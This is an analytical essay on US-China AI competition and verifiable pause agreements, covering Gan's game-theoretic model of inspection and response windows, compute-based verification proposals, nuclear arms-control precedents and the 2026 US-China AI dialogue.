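Anthropic has argued for widening the American lead while that is still possible. Its paper on AI leadership in 2028 describes one future in which democracies are far ahead and another in which China is close behind. To reach the first, the paper recommends tighter controls on advanced chips, action to stop Chinese labs from using American models to train their own, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument needs independent support.

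Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought paper, that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which matters more than its lead of a few months in research. As AI takes over more of the work, computing power can increasingly provide researchers, workers and, if necessary, military capacity. The United States could then slow down for a while and still be able to speed up again.

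In Gan's model, nine times the computing power makes research three times as fast at the same level of capability. The advantage is smaller if China pools its computing power and the United States does not, an objection that Parrack also considers. If the American total were split equally among three labs, each would have three times the computing power of a single Chinese project and would do research about 1.7 times as fast.

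Better security might lengthen the lead more than tighter chip controls would. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, while halving diffusion from the leader adds 2.9. The model leaves out the downsides of either policy. Diffusion happens through published research and staff who change jobs as well as through theft, so halving it would require restrictions that many researchers would dislike.

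A state can also use its lead in diplomacy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead to gain time and leverage while developing technology to verify agreements between countries that distrust each other. The two policies are compatible only if the rival still expects to gain from an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

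### An agreement and its time limit

A joint pause can serve each state's own interest, even without inspectors, when fear of catastrophe is great enough, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Gan examines a harder case, in which each country prefers a joint pause to a race but would gain most by advancing secretly while the other paused.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff to this country |
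|---|---|---|
| Advances | Pauses | 3.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Advances | Advances | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculated these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 and control over AI is worth 4, which the two countries share equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause, for example, gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

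Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance. Inspections help because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets the 1.0 of an open race instead of 3.2. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, honesty pays when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p*

This holds once *p* reaches about 32 percent, which is a low requirement. Meeting it makes cheating a bad bet but doesn't prevent it, and at that level a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 percent of the time.

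Inspectors need to catch the cheat within the response window, the time a state has to answer a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. If inspections uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window lasts *w* months, then *p* is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Reaching 32 percent requires

*m* = 0.383/*w*

A shorter window therefore needs more intensive inspection. Gan assumes that inspecting at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Each country's payoff from a joint pause is only 1.5 higher than from a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months long.

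At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader, so the leader can accept the agreement. But that time shrinks even if both countries comply, because their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months while their AI models stay the same. A secret programme that began in month 24 would have 16 times as much computing power as one that began on the first day.

| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Monitoring needed, *m* | Will both countries pay for it? |
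|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that at least one of the two countries would refuse to pay for enough inspection. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, a cheat would need more time to catch up than remains in the planned 36-month pause. If inspections cost twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

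A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can sustain the agreement only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and can last until month 25.5. Gan takes the growth in chips as given, but an agreement that froze the number of chips as well would remove the reason the window shrinks.

### How far to trust the dates

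Gan's dates are sensitive to how much computing power the follower has. Month 18.9 comes from the main example, in which the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. The American advantage that makes Parrack hopeful is much smaller, because a nine-to-one ratio would give China about 11 percent. In Gan's results for rivals closer in computing power, a follower of roughly that strength could catch up in 8 or 9 months at the start, and the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months.

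Salib's point about second place also matters, because the follower gains less from the agreement if the leader keeps more than half of the control over AI. The agreement lasts only until month 10.8 if the leader keeps 55 percent, and until month 2.9 if it keeps 60 percent. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. In a model like Gan's, any threat that made refusal worse for China would make it willing to accept a greater burden from inspections, but it could also make Chinese leaders trust American inspectors less.

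The threat to restart the race must also be believable. Gan's payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, but Gan's simulated race has an 80 percent chance. At 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so inspections would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. An agreement can therefore fail if racing is too dangerous for the threat to be believable, or if it is so much safer that the countries have little to gain by pausing.

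Gan also treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI. In the simulation, however, a leader that restarts on schedule still completes its takeoff first, because the follower has nobody left to copy. Being passed matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to attack or make demands. If it cannot, the agreement is sturdier than Gan's dates suggest.

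A 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with a risk of 27 percent instead of 29 percent. But a joint pause can last longer without the rival catching up. With a 24-month joint pause, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger, but 79 percent if the second country also completes its takeoff. The agreement would therefore need terms for what happens after the pause.

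### What inspectors could check

The AI Futures Project describes such an agreement in its Plan A scenario. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Labs train models only in audited facilities, and both countries make their research transparent.

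Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, but the two are not exactly comparable, because Plan A's pause would come at a much higher level of AI. Timing is a bigger problem, because according to the November 2026 forecasts, AI may well match top experts before 2028, which is before Plan A's agreement begins.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. The paper considers an agreement that would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and rely on several kinds of inspection.

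| What inspectors check | How they could do it | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Track output from the few factories that make advanced chips | Production spreads to many factories |
| Existing chips | Gather large clusters into monitored data centres | Smuggling, stockpiling or chips at secret military sites |
| Training runs | Use monitoring devices that tell training from ordinary use | Tampering, or training spread across many small sites |
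| Research | Keep track of leading researchers and interview them | Classified programmes, or AI that does the research |

New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies supply the machines and memory needed to make them. Most existing AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors can miss some chips as long as they are confident that no country has hidden enough for a large training run. If nobody trusts the monitoring devices, a country could disconnect its chips from power and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but it would lose the income from using them.

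Better algorithms would steadily weaken any limit on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 after two years at the slower rate and about 28 at the faster. Inspectors could find a site with 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit in an office. An agreement that lasted more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well.

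An agreement to slow down is harder to verify once a dangerous model exists. A model that may take tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government that deleted every copy it knew about would still have no way to prove that to a rival. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent such models from being trained.

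This conclusion follows if inspectors cannot verify deletion, but governments may already be late. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more dangerous one. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that some models already meet or nearly meet this definition. An agreement made now might have to cover how countries use their existing models as well as what they train.

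### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, without letting inspectors into each other's bases, because satellites could count silos and submarines well enough. A 1987 treaty banning a whole class of missiles added inspections on the ground, and each side watched the other destroy its missiles. By contrast, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

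Gan cites an American assessment of a later nuclear treaty, START, which treated collecting information as only one part of verification. The others were judging whether a violation mattered and having time to respond. Governments had plenty of time to respond to nuclear violations, because a few hidden missiles could not overturn the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. They might have less time with AI, since a few months of hidden research could be enough to overturn the balance.

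Arms control is rare even when both sides want it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, inspections that reveal where a country keeps its missiles also help an enemy target them. In AI, an inspector who sees enough of a training run to know its purpose may also learn how to copy its methods. Copying them would narrow the gap between the countries and so shorten the response window that the inspections were meant to protect.

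Gan's monitoring cost covers only money and other resources, not this danger. Including it would make an agreement end earlier or prevent one altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Barnett's plan builds on, accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It still supports the agreement, on the grounds that a race would be more dangerous. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could reduce the leaks, but both countries would have to trust them.

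Military AI software is much harder to count than missiles. A missile has to be built in a factory, sits in one place and is gone once destroyed, whereas an army can copy software in minutes and reinstall it after an inspector leaves. Two drones with identical hardware might run different programs, only one of which waits for a person to approve each strike, and a routine update could remove that requirement. Chips are ambiguous too, since the same ones can be used to run a shopping website or plan a bombing campaign.

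A limit on very large training runs may be easier to verify than a limit on autonomous weapons, even though it affects a more valuable technology, because training at the frontier still needs buildings, electricity and thousands of specialised chips. This advantage will last only as long as frontier training stays that large.

### Diplomacy so far

Governments have mostly signed statements of principle about military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states endorsed. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, and China did not join it. At the United Nations, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, but the group works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding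 treaty by 2026 on weapons that act without human control. These efforts concern how armies use AI and would not limit a race to build superintelligence.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing cause to be careful about what it reveals.

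China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

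Some critics think American language about China makes such talks harder. The Straits Times letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026) points out that Amodei's September essay seeks Chinese cooperation while calling China a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledges that the study did not test political leaders. The essay's language also did not prevent the September agreement, which came less than two weeks after many people had read the essay.

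The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had yet to take place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would depend on each government to report its own problems. It would not let either country count the other's chips or check its training runs, which an agreement to slow down would require.
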